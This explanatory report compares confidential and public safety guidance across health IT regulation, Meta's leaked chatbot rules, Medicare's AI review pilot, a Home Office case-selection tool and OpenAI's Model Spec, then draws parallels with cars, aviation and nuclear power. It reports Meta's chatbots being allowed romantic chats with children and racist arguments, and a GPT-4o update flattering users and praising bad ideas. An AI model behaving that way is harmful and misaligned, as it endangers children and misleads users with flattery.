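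ONC issued the final version of its HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It kept its proposed change on source attributes, however. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule ends the duties to display source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28.

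#### The reasons for repeal

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The claim about clinicians is plausible, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read about training data. But most of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some argued that the actual readers of the information were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Such a team might read it once, before the hospital buys a tool, and use it to protect thousands of patients. Counting how often clinicians open the information would miss almost all of this use.

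The objection would be stronger with evidence that those teams rejected tools, changed thresholds or excluded groups of patients because of something in the source attributes. If they almost never did, ONC was largely right about the attributes' usefulness, even if it was wrong about who read them.

The Department of Health and Human Services, of which ONC is part, estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the source attributes cost. Epic wrote briefs years before they were required and will probably continue, because hospitals expect them. Customers of smaller vendors have more to lose from removing the requirement, although those vendors may also have found the paperwork hardest to afford.

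ONC's argument about other regulators has a gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the rule against discrimination. A sepsis model that is equally inaccurate for everyone might not break that rule.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask for. (The EU is moving in the opposite direction, with its coming requirement that developers give deployers instructions for use.)

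Because of the repeal, someone with access to the briefs could also compare those from 2024, 2026 and 2028 by repeating Lu and colleagues' count. If the briefs became more complete under the rule and less complete afterwards, the legal duty probably made a difference. This comparison would not test the effect of publication, because the rule never gave the public access to them.

### Safety cases in the NHS

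England's National Health Service (NHS) requires organisations that deploy health software to write their own safety documents as well as receive the manufacturer's. Under the DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer must identify the software's hazards and explain in a clinical safety case why the product is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the deploying organisation to do the same for its own setting.

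The manufacturer of the overnight-risk tool might warn that its scores are unreliable for dialysis patients. The hospital would then have to decide and write down what its nurses should do about those patients. This requirement addresses a weakness of the American arrangement, in which a hospital can receive a warning and never turn it into an instruction.

NHS hospitals are also subject to freedom of information law. A patient can ask for a hospital's safety case, and the hospital needs a legal ground to refuse. A researcher could send the same request to every NHS hospital trust and count how many have a safety case. A missing safety case would show that the hospital had not met the standard, although, as with the surgical checklists, a completed one would not prove that anyone follows it.

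## AI cases in which non-public guidance came to light

Journalists and campaigners have obtained non-public documents on several automated systems. In 2025 Reuters obtained the rules Meta used to train its chatbots. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the guides British immigration officials follow when using IPIC, a case-selection tool. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, obtained records on WISeR, a trial in which private companies use AI to help decide which treatments Medicare pays for. OpenAI's Model Spec is a useful comparison because it was already public when one of OpenAI's models violated it.

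| | Meta's chatbot rules | WISeR | IPIC | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had it | Meta's staff and contractors | The Medicare agency and its vendors | Home Office staff | Anyone |
| What it said | Chatbots may have romantic conversations with children | Poor quality costs a vendor 5–10% of its pay | Staff must explain rejecting a recommendation, but not accepting one | Models should not flatter users |
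| Who approved it | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI |
| How it got out | Leak | Lawsuit | Information request and complaint to a regulator | OpenAI published it |
| What changed | Meta deleted the passages on children | Nothing yet that can be traced to the release | A regulator began investigating | OpenAI withdrew the faulty model update |
| How soon | Two weeks at most after Reuters asked | – | Over ten months after the release | Three days |

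### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's staff and contractors used a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters article republished by Global News, lists the company's chief ethicist among those who approved the document.

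These rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, as long as it did not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection if it added that this was untrue. The rules barred chatbots from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice, and one entry suggested answering a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

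Reuters sent Meta questions in August 2025 and published its report on August 14. By then, the prospect of publicity had led Meta to delete the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. He also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged.

It is unclear why so many senior people approved the rule on children. They may have read it and agreed, in which case the approval process lacked outside pressure, or they may have missed it while skimming 200 pages because nobody was reading carefully. Stone's description of the rule as an error fits the second explanation better, but the age limit fits the first, since somebody must have thought about where to set it.

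Either way, one sceptical outsider could probably have spotted the problem, because recognising it takes no specialist knowledge, unlike the flaw in the overnight-risk tool's advice. An embedded assessor allowed to read the rulebook could have caught it without the rulebook being published, though Meta would still have had to act on the objection.

Before Meta's written standards became public, The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the company's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Stone told Reuters that Meta prohibited such conversations with minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. Outsiders would have had little reason to doubt that explanation if they had not seen the standards. The standards allowed some of these conversations, so stricter enforcement would not have stopped them.

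#### After the leak

Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document. In a letter that September, Markey (2025), a US senator, asked Meta for a copy and for an explanation of how it approves the examples in the document. He also asked whether the staff who test the chatbots for dangerous behaviour can read the standards. This matters because testers can't report a bad rule they don't know about.

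The Federal Trade Commission also ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Later in September, Business Insider obtained newer guidelines for Meta's contractors, which prohibited romantic roleplay with minors. Outsiders therefore needed a second leak for independent evidence that the rules had changed.

Not everything that happened to Meta after the leak should be attributed to it. In August 2026, the company reached settlements with state attorneys general that could cost it about $18 billion, but these should not be treated as a penalty for the chatbot rules. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes the changes to Facebook and Instagram that the settlements require.

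The software developer Simon Willison finds it understandable but frustrating that Meta kept the document confidential. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, calls documents like this some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave. Meta has a reason to hide some details. The standards draw fine distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable pictures of violence, for example, and someone who knew them could write requests that stop just short of the limit. But publishing a general rule on how chatbots should treat children would not help anyone do this.

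### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays for most procedures without approving them in advance. Since January 1, 2026, doctors in six states have had to either request approval for 13 types of treatment, such as steroid injections in the spine, or face a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to do these reviews with the help of AI. A clinician must review every denial.

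CMS pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

EFF asked CMS for records on January 29, 2026, and sued in March, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). The request, attached to the complaint, covered any tests of the companies' technology. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. On October 27, Cohen and Guariglia announced more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). The public waited over seven months for the first documents, while the programme was already affecting patients.

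#### Guidance for the vendors

The September release included the WISeR Data Reporting Guide, which this report counts as non-public guidance. CMS had said publicly that it would pay companies less for poor quality scores, which measure the speed and accuracy of their decisions. EFF found in the guide that the reduction is only 5–10%.

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a law firm's note on the case, reports EFF's allegation that companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied claims. At that rate, a company that denied a $5,000 procedure would earn $1,000. A poor quality score would reduce that to $900 to $950. The possibility of a successful appeal is a much stronger deterrent because the company would then earn nothing, but it works only if patients appeal.

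Anyone who knew only that CMS adjusts pay for quality could easily have thought the safeguard stronger than it is. Publishing the percentage also seems unlikely to help anyone cheat, since the companies with a reason to game the system already had the guide.

#### Enforcement records

The October release attracted attention mostly for the letters CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. These letters are enforcement records, so they show what CMS did when companies fell short of its requirements, not what it had originally told them to do.

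Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters for Newsweek:

| Company and state | Date of letter | What CMS had found |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit for an initial decision was three |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | An online portal still not working after an extended deadline |
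| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters sent to patients or providers |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17 | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |

CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. Nonalgorithmic points out that CMS did not tell the public about these demands.

The letters partly support the case for confidential oversight. CMS noticed serious problems within weeks and had the power to punish the companies, which no newspaper has. Genzeon replied that it had dealt with most causes of its backlog, and Zyter said that by February 28, the day after its letter, it was meeting the programme's deadlines. These are the companies' own accounts, however. In April, Innovaccer still had not finished building or testing some features, according to status reports that EFF obtained.

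Secrecy still disadvantaged people outside CMS. An Arizona doctor waiting for a letter could not tell whether it had been lost in the mail or the company had never sent any. With a public notice, the doctor would have known to phone instead of waiting. Congress also had less information. In July, three months before EFF published the letters, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The senators might have voted the same way even if the letters had been public.

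Much of what the records showed was already known in outline. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that were once completed in about two. The internal documents made it harder to dismiss such complaints as exaggeration. One status report mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care, though some doctors told CMS that delays had left patients in pain.

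#### How the clinicians use the AI

For an outsider, one of the most important questions about WISeR is whether the clinicians really check the AI's recommendations. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. They therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. (Nonalgorithmic presents these percentages alongside the October records, but Crowell & Moring had reported them months earlier.)

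This is fairly good evidence that clinicians in Texas did not simply accept the AI's recommendations. It does not show whether they were right about the 16% they still refused, or whether reviewers at the other five companies were as independent. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes CMS's assurance that clinicians follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures" and describes EFF's concern that they may lack the time and authority to overrule the AI. The lawsuit has so far revealed much more about how CMS supervises the companies than about how their AI works.

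### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select people for enforcement action, such as preparing them for removal from the country. The tool applies rules that officials wrote and does not learn from data, so it is AI only in a loose sense. But its users, like a nurse with a risk score, have to decide when to overrule it.

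Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) describes how the staff guides became public. An official inspector mentioned IPIC in a 2021 report. In November that year another group, the Public Law Project, asked for the training materials, and the Home Office refused. Privacy International asked in October 2023 and was also refused. It then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information and data protection. The Home Office released redacted guides on October 1, 2024, almost three years after the first request.

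#### Accepting and rejecting recommendations

Officials can accept or reject a recommendation from IPIC, but the guides require them to explain only rejections. In the part of the tool that deals with removals, officials have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance, after which they can no longer correct it on the same screen.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes busy officials to agree with the tool. The concern is reasonable. If rejecting a case took five minutes longer than accepting it, an official with 40 cases could save more than three hours by accepting them all.

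The Home Office has a partial answer. According to the guides, explanations for rejections help it find faults in the rules or the data. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) also records the Home Office as saying that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting them. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system.

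By collecting explanations only when officials reject a recommendation, the Home Office learns about the mistakes they caught but not those they missed. It could learn about both by also asking officials to explain a random tenth of their acceptances. Knowing the share of recommendations that officials accept would also help outsiders, though a high share could mean either that the tool is accurate or that officials are not checking.

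The guides therefore show a plausible weakness, but not that it harmed anyone. An outsider would need to see individual cases to show that an official accepted a bad recommendation because rejecting it was more work.

#### What the Home Office kept secret

The released guides still had many redactions, including most of the possible reasons for rejecting a removal case. The Home Office argued that people who knew how IPIC filters and ranks cases could make their own cases look low-priority. Privacy International replied that knowing what the tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches the recommendation. The ICO sided with the Home Office in November 2024, partly because of examples it could not publish.

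The Home Office's argument is strong for the filters, which resemble the bank's fraud threshold discussed earlier, but weak for the procedure officials follow afterwards. A migrant cannot evade enforcement by knowing that an official has five days to reverse an acceptance. Yet for almost a year the Home Office used the same argument to withhold all of the guides' contents from Privacy International. It could have redacted the filters and released the rest at the start.

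The Home Office was also inconsistent about a related tool, which recommended whether people should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It refused to give the Public Law Project the training guide, but in April 2024 it sent a redacted copy to a law firm, Duncan Lewis, and said it no longer used any such tool. It later said it had stopped in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient. But another law firm received a Home Office letter dated May 2024 that referred to an automated recommendation in a client's case. Outsiders could notice the contradiction only because several organisations had asked separately and compared the answers.

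#### The complaint to the regulator

The guides gave Privacy International evidence for a second, broader complaint, which it filed with the ICO on August 18, 2025. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) summarises its claims that both tools breach data protection law, partly because human review is inadequate. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the ICO is looking into them.

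Disclosure worked much more slowly here than at Meta. It is easy to see what is wrong with a chatbot flirting with a child, but the problem with IPIC's time limits takes longer to explain. Meta also depends on users and advertisers, who can leave, whereas people facing removal from Britain cannot choose another agency to handle their cases. Their position is closer to that of workers in areas with weak unions, where Johnson's study of workplace safety found that publicity had essentially no effect.

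### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. By April 2025 the spec included a rule against sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with whatever they say. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon shared examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

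Because the rule was public, anyone could establish that the model had broken it. The fault had to lie in how OpenAI had trained or tested the model. That May, the company published an account saying it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which may have rewarded flattery. It also admitted that none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and that it had released the model although some expert testers felt it was slightly off. With Meta's chatbots, outsiders could not tell whether the rules were bad or the chatbots were breaking them until the rulebook leaked.

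Publishing the rule did not prevent the failure, however. OpenAI had said publicly that its models should not flatter people, then released one without checking whether it did. As with surgical checklists, a sensible public instruction achieved little without a good test of whether it was followed.

The quick withdrawal is only weak evidence for the value of publication. Millions of people were using ChatGPT and could see the flattery, so they would have complained even if they had never heard of the Model Spec. Few members of the public will ever see a bad recommendation from IPIC. Public guidance probably makes more difference for a system like IPIC, because a lawyer who sees one client's file can compare it with the rules.

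OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept some firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

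This may produce better models, but it could also make them harder for outsiders to check. A journalist can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot flatters people, but two reasonable people could disagree about whether it showed enough care. So the earlier versions remain useful, because anyone can compare them with the new one and ask OpenAI whether it still wants its models to follow a rule it removed.

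### The selection effect

Employees are more likely to leak a shocking document than a sensible one, and newspapers are more likely to report it. The cases outsiders can see therefore differ systematically from those they cannot, which is known as a selection effect. For this reason, Meta's rulebook is not good evidence that confidential guidance is usually bad.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose companies have 1,000 confidential rulebooks, and 50 contain a serious fault. If one in five of the faulty rulebooks and one in 200 of the sound ones become public, outsiders will see ten faulty rulebooks and about five sound ones. About two-thirds of the rulebooks they see will be faulty, compared with 5% of all rulebooks.

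Outsiders also cannot infer the number of faulty rulebooks from the number of scandals. They should expect one scandal if 50 rulebooks are faulty and one in 50 of those leaks, or if 500 are faulty and one in 500 of those leaks. The leak of Meta's rules shows that several departments of a large company can approve a terrible rule in private, but it does not show how common such rules are.

The effect is weaker for documents obtained through the courts or information laws. EFF asked for whole categories of records, so CMS had to release routine reports along with embarrassing ones. Even so, EFF chose WISeR because doctors and politicians were already criticising it, and people mostly read the worst examples from more than 1,800 pages. Similarly, crash investigators gain access to a car or aircraft maker's internal documents after something has gone wrong.

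Redaction, by contrast, can make guidance look better than it is. The Home Office proposed which parts of the IPIC guides to withhold, and those parts could be worse than the visible ones. The ICO read them and accepted the reasons for withholding them, but its task was to decide whether disclosure would harm immigration control, not whether the guidance was good.

Published guidance is also a biased sample, because companies know that outsiders will read it. OpenAI, for example, could publish an admirable Model Spec and keep more awkward instructions private. Comparing leaked rulebooks with published ones would therefore exaggerate how much confidential and public guidance differ in quality.

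Hospital researchers have partly avoided these problems with Epic's models because they could test accurate ones as well as the disappointing sepsis model. A regulator or an embedded assessor could do something similar for company rulebooks by reading a random sample. The assessor would have to publish only how many rulebooks had a serious fault and what kind, not the text itself.

A fairly small sample would be enough. If 5% of rulebooks were faulty, the chance of finding no faulty ones in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean rulebooks would therefore be good evidence that the share was below 5%, provided companies could not choose which rulebooks to hand over and the assessor could recognise a fault.

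## Cases from cars, aircraft and nuclear power

Car makers, airlines and nuclear operators have restricted who can read safety guidance for much longer than AI companies have. In two of the best-documented failures, General Motors' ignition switch and the DC-10 cargo door, warnings went to dealers or airlines but not to the people in the car or plane. NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents and the nuclear industry's program for evaluating its own plants also keep a lot secret, but they have good reputations. What each system kept secret seems to matter more than whether a regulator had access, since regulators knew about both the ignition switch and the cargo door. NASA and the nuclear industry conceal who made a mistake but pass the lesson on to the people most likely to repeat it.

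### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The car could then stall, which disabled the power steering, anti-lock brakes and air bags, as CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes.

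GM's engineers knew early on that the key moved too easily. A company chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) shows that they opened a problem report in October 2004 and closed it without action. In June 2005 they opened an investigation and closed it five days later with a plan to issue a bulletin. GM had considered engineering fixes but decided none was "an acceptable business case", according to documents quoted at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

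#### What dealers and owners knew

GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to owners, in February 2005. GM told dealers that drivers could accidentally switch off the ignition and that the car could stall. It asked dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains.

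In December 2005 GM issued a formal service bulletin with similar advice. An early draft contained the word "stall", but the final version did not. Valukas found that GM generally avoided this "hot" word in bulletins because it might suggest that the company should recall the cars instead.

This fits the earlier prediction that authors write more frankly for a small audience. GM used the word in a notice for dealers but left it out of a bulletin that also went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls. This is only one example, and GM had more reason to worry about a regulator than about the public. Still, sending a regulator a copy may make a document less informative unless the law specifies what it must contain.

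NHTSA posted a vague summary of the bulletin on its website instead of the bulletin itself, according to *GM Ignition Switch Technical Service Bulletin (TSB)*, a note from the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group. An owner who found the summary would not have learned that the key could turn off the ignition, that a lighter key chain would help, or that dealers had an insert for the key that made it harder to turn by accident.

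GM's warranty records later showed that dealers had given the insert to only 474 customers. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told Insurance Journal (2014) that service bulletins may lead to repairs on 10% or fewer of the affected vehicles, because owners have to come in on their own and often have to ask about the specific problem.

Owners could have protected themselves without visiting a dealer. General Motors' *Ignition Switch and Lock Cylinder Recall Update* (2014), a message to dealers during the eventual recall, described the cars as safe to drive if owners removed everything from the key ring except the key. A letter with the same advice in 2005 would have cost little. Some owners would have thrown it away, but the rest could have followed the advice in a few seconds.

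#### The missing connection to the air bags

GM's engineers treated the faulty ignition switch as an inconvenience partly because nobody at the company had realized that it was disabling the air bags, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). They knew that the key could turn and, separately, that air bags were failing to open in some crashes.

In October 2006, two young women died in Wisconsin when a Cobalt crashed and its air bags did not open. A state trooper investigating the crash obtained GM's bulletin, found complaints from other drivers, and suggested in an early 2007 report that the problem described in the bulletin was linked to the air bag failure, years before GM made the connection. Crash investigators from Indiana University, working for NHTSA, raised the same possibility that April. NHTSA's report on the crash included the bulletin,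 but the agency did not open a formal defect investigation.

The trooper's report is good evidence that outside readers can find what insiders miss. It also shows that finding a problem may not be enough to get it fixed, because the agency that could force a recall had the explanation in its files for seven years.

The switch change finally came to light after Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a Cobalt in 2010 and her parents sued. Their lawyer's engineer took apart switches of different ages and discovered that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The chronology published by the House confirms that GM approved a new plunger and spring in April 2006 but kept the old part number. GM's investigators had been comparing old and new cars without knowing that the switches were different.

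GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 and at first linked the switch to at least 13 deaths, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Valukas blamed ignorance and delay, not a deliberate cover-up, and GM forced out 15 employees. Publishing the bulletin would have given owners the one piece of advice they could use, although it would not have ended the confusion inside GM.

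#### The 2012 law on dealer communications

Car makers already had to send NHTSA copies of what they told dealers and owners about defects, as NHTSA (2016) explains in guidance to the industry. MAP-21, a law of July 6, 2012, required the Department of Transportation to post those copies on a public website with a searchable index. The department did not do so and was sued, as Public Citizen's *Center for Auto Safety v. Foxx* describes. In March 2016, almost four years after the law passed, NHTSA announced that it would post all the communications and the manufacturers' indexes to them.

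The system now works much more as Congress intended. Manufacturers upload their communications and fill in an online form, which supplies the index. The duty covers far more than recalls. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Manufacturer Communications* (2025), an archived copy of the collection, lists any defect, failure or malfunction "beyond normal deterioration in use" among the subjects manufacturers must report.

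But NHTSA depends on manufacturers to submit all their notices, and the public cannot easily tell when one is missing. The posting rule also doesn't require anyone to alert the owners of affected cars, so they have to search, as employers had to search OSHA's database in Johnson's study of workplace safety. The Center for Auto Safety argues that disclosing GM's dealer communications could have saved lives. This is plausible, though the benefit would probably have come more from journalists, lawyers and police officers finding them than from drivers looking for them.

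### The DC-10 cargo door

On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off near Windsor, Ontario, at about 12,000 feet. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land, and nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that a handler could make the door look locked when it was not. In tests, a force of about 120 pounds on the outside handle bent the mechanism enough to close a small vent door, which should have stayed open as a warning. The bending could also switch off the cockpit warning light.

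The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had two main ways to get the door fixed. It could issue an airworthiness directive, which is public and legally binding, or let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, send airlines a service bulletin, which is neither public nor binding. According to the FAA's history of the case, the agency had drafted a directive but agreed to the company's proposal to use bulletins. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that company executives talked the agency out of the directive.

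| Date | Step | Available to the public? | Binding on airlines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, 1972 | Bulletin 52-35: a port for viewing the lock pins, and instructions on the door | No, sent to airlines | No |
| July 3, 1972 | Bulletin 52-37: a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle | No, sent to airlines | No |
| July 6, 1972 | NTSB recommends a redesigned lock and vents in the cabin floor | Yes | No |
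| October 25, 1973 | Bulletin 52-49: a redesigned lock | No, sent to airlines | No |
| March 6, 1974 | FAA directive requiring the 1972 fixes | Yes | Yes |
| March 22, 1974 | Amended directive requiring the redesigned lock | Yes | Yes |

On March 3, 1974, after the redesign but before the directive, the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after the plane left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died.

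#### Privacy or optional status

The public knew about the hazard before the crash. Less than a month after the Windsor accident, the NTSB publicly released its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), which described how the door could fail and what would prevent it. A journalist or a worried pilot could have read them almost two years before the crash. The problem was that the public could not tell which aircraft were still dangerous.

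Making the repairs optional slowed them. Airlines usually take bulletins seriously, especially those marked "alert", but the bulletin about the support plate was not marked that way. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* notes that regulators can ground an aircraft only for ignoring a directive. Time reports that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after a bulletin went out, although the FAA's former head maintained that bulletins worked as well as directives.

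Even a binding directive might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. It was on McDonnell Douglas's assembly line when the company decided to fit the plate. Workers never fitted it, but three inspectors signed records showing that they had. An airline ordered to comply would have checked the records and reported that the plate was already in place. The FAA makes the same point in its history and says it is unclear whether a directive would have prevented the accident.

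Different remedies would have dealt with different faults:

| Change | Likely effect on the Turkish aircraft |
|---|---|
| Publish the bulletins but leave them optional | Small, because the airline already had them and the records looked complete |
| Make the 1972 bulletins binding, but rely on records | Small, for the same reason |
| Make them binding and inspect every door | An inspector could have seen that the plate was missing |
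| Require the redesigned lock that the NTSB had proposed | Nobody could have closed the vent door with the pins out of place |

The French investigators criticised the fix for being optional, and wrote that nobody had used appropriate means to bring it to the attention of the people concerned. Those people included the handler who closed the door in Paris, who could not read the English instructions on it. Nobody looked through the viewing port before take-off, and it was too narrow to be much use. After the crash, NTSB staff inspected other DC-10s and found the lock pins hard to see even with a flashlight (*Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29*, 1974).

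Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote the most candid warning in the case. In a memo, he predicted that DC-10 cargo doors would come open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His superiors did not dispute the facts. They worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes if it raised the matter, and they did not pass the memo on. It came out in the lawsuits after the crash. Applegate may have been able to write so bluntly because the memo was confidential, but confidentiality also let his managers weigh the warning against the cost without anyone else knowing.

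After Paris, the FAA's directives were both public and binding. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) required a specially trained person to check every cargo door before each flight until the airline fitted an improved warning system. A later directive required stronger floors or better venting on the Boeing 747, the Lockheed L-1011 and the Airbus A300 as well. Yet the FAA did not review the door designs of other airliners until 1989, after a cargo door came off a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers died. The Paris crash was well known in aviation, but for 15 years nobody had made the FAA apply the lesson about doors to other aircraft.

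### NASA's confidential aviation reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Because United had an internal reporting programme, it warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

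This non-public safety guidance was good and probably protected the people who received it, but it failed because it did not go beyond one company.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

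#### Who reports and what protection they get

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the rest.

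The FAA has promised two kinds of protection. It does not use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. It also waives the fine or suspension for a violation that it discovers in some other way, as long as the person:

- filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- did not break the rule deliberately;
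- did not commit a crime, cause an accident, or show a lack of competence;
- has not had another violation in the previous five years.

The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record. Even so, a pilot has a strong reason to report flying too low by accident, but no reason to report doing it for fun.

NASA publishes a selection of the reports in a searchable database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter. It removes the names of people and airlines but usually leaves the type of aircraft and a detailed account of what happened, so a pilot at another company can learn from a mistake without knowing who made it. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards directly to the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport.

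#### Evidence on safety

People in aviation have filed more than two million reports, so the protection evidently persuades many of them to report. A change in Danish law gives a better idea of how much such protection matters. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory for aviation staff but also confidential and largely free of punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase is too large to be a coincidence, but the figures do not separate the effects of confidentiality, immunity and the new duty to report.

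It is much harder to show that NASA's system prevents accidents. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become very rare since 1976, but the TWA crash also led the FAA to require ground-proximity alarms in airliners, which address the same danger directly, and better training and collision-avoidance equipment came later. NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

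Confidentiality that protects people who report hazards can easily expand to protect the industry. Starting in 2001, NASA tried to measure aviation hazards directly by surveying about 24,000 randomly selected airline pilots, which avoided self-selection. In 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press because they might damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' commercial interests. This reason had nothing to do with encouraging candour, since the pilots had already answered and nobody wanted their names. NASA released an edited version after Congress objected.

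### Peer review of nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check that plants met them. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down every plant.

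About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends around two weeks watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the findings to the utility's chief executive. It does not publish the rating or the report.

Ratings do circulate among the chief executives, who care about each other's opinions. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president went through the plants' ratings in front of all of them. A bad rating was embarrassing, and the other chief executives had good reason to be annoyed about it, because an accident would hurt them too.

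Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the operators of every reactor in the country must contribute. The maximum is more than $150 million per reactor, or over $14 billion across about 95 reactors. The utilities also own a mutual insurer that covers damage and long shutdowns. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

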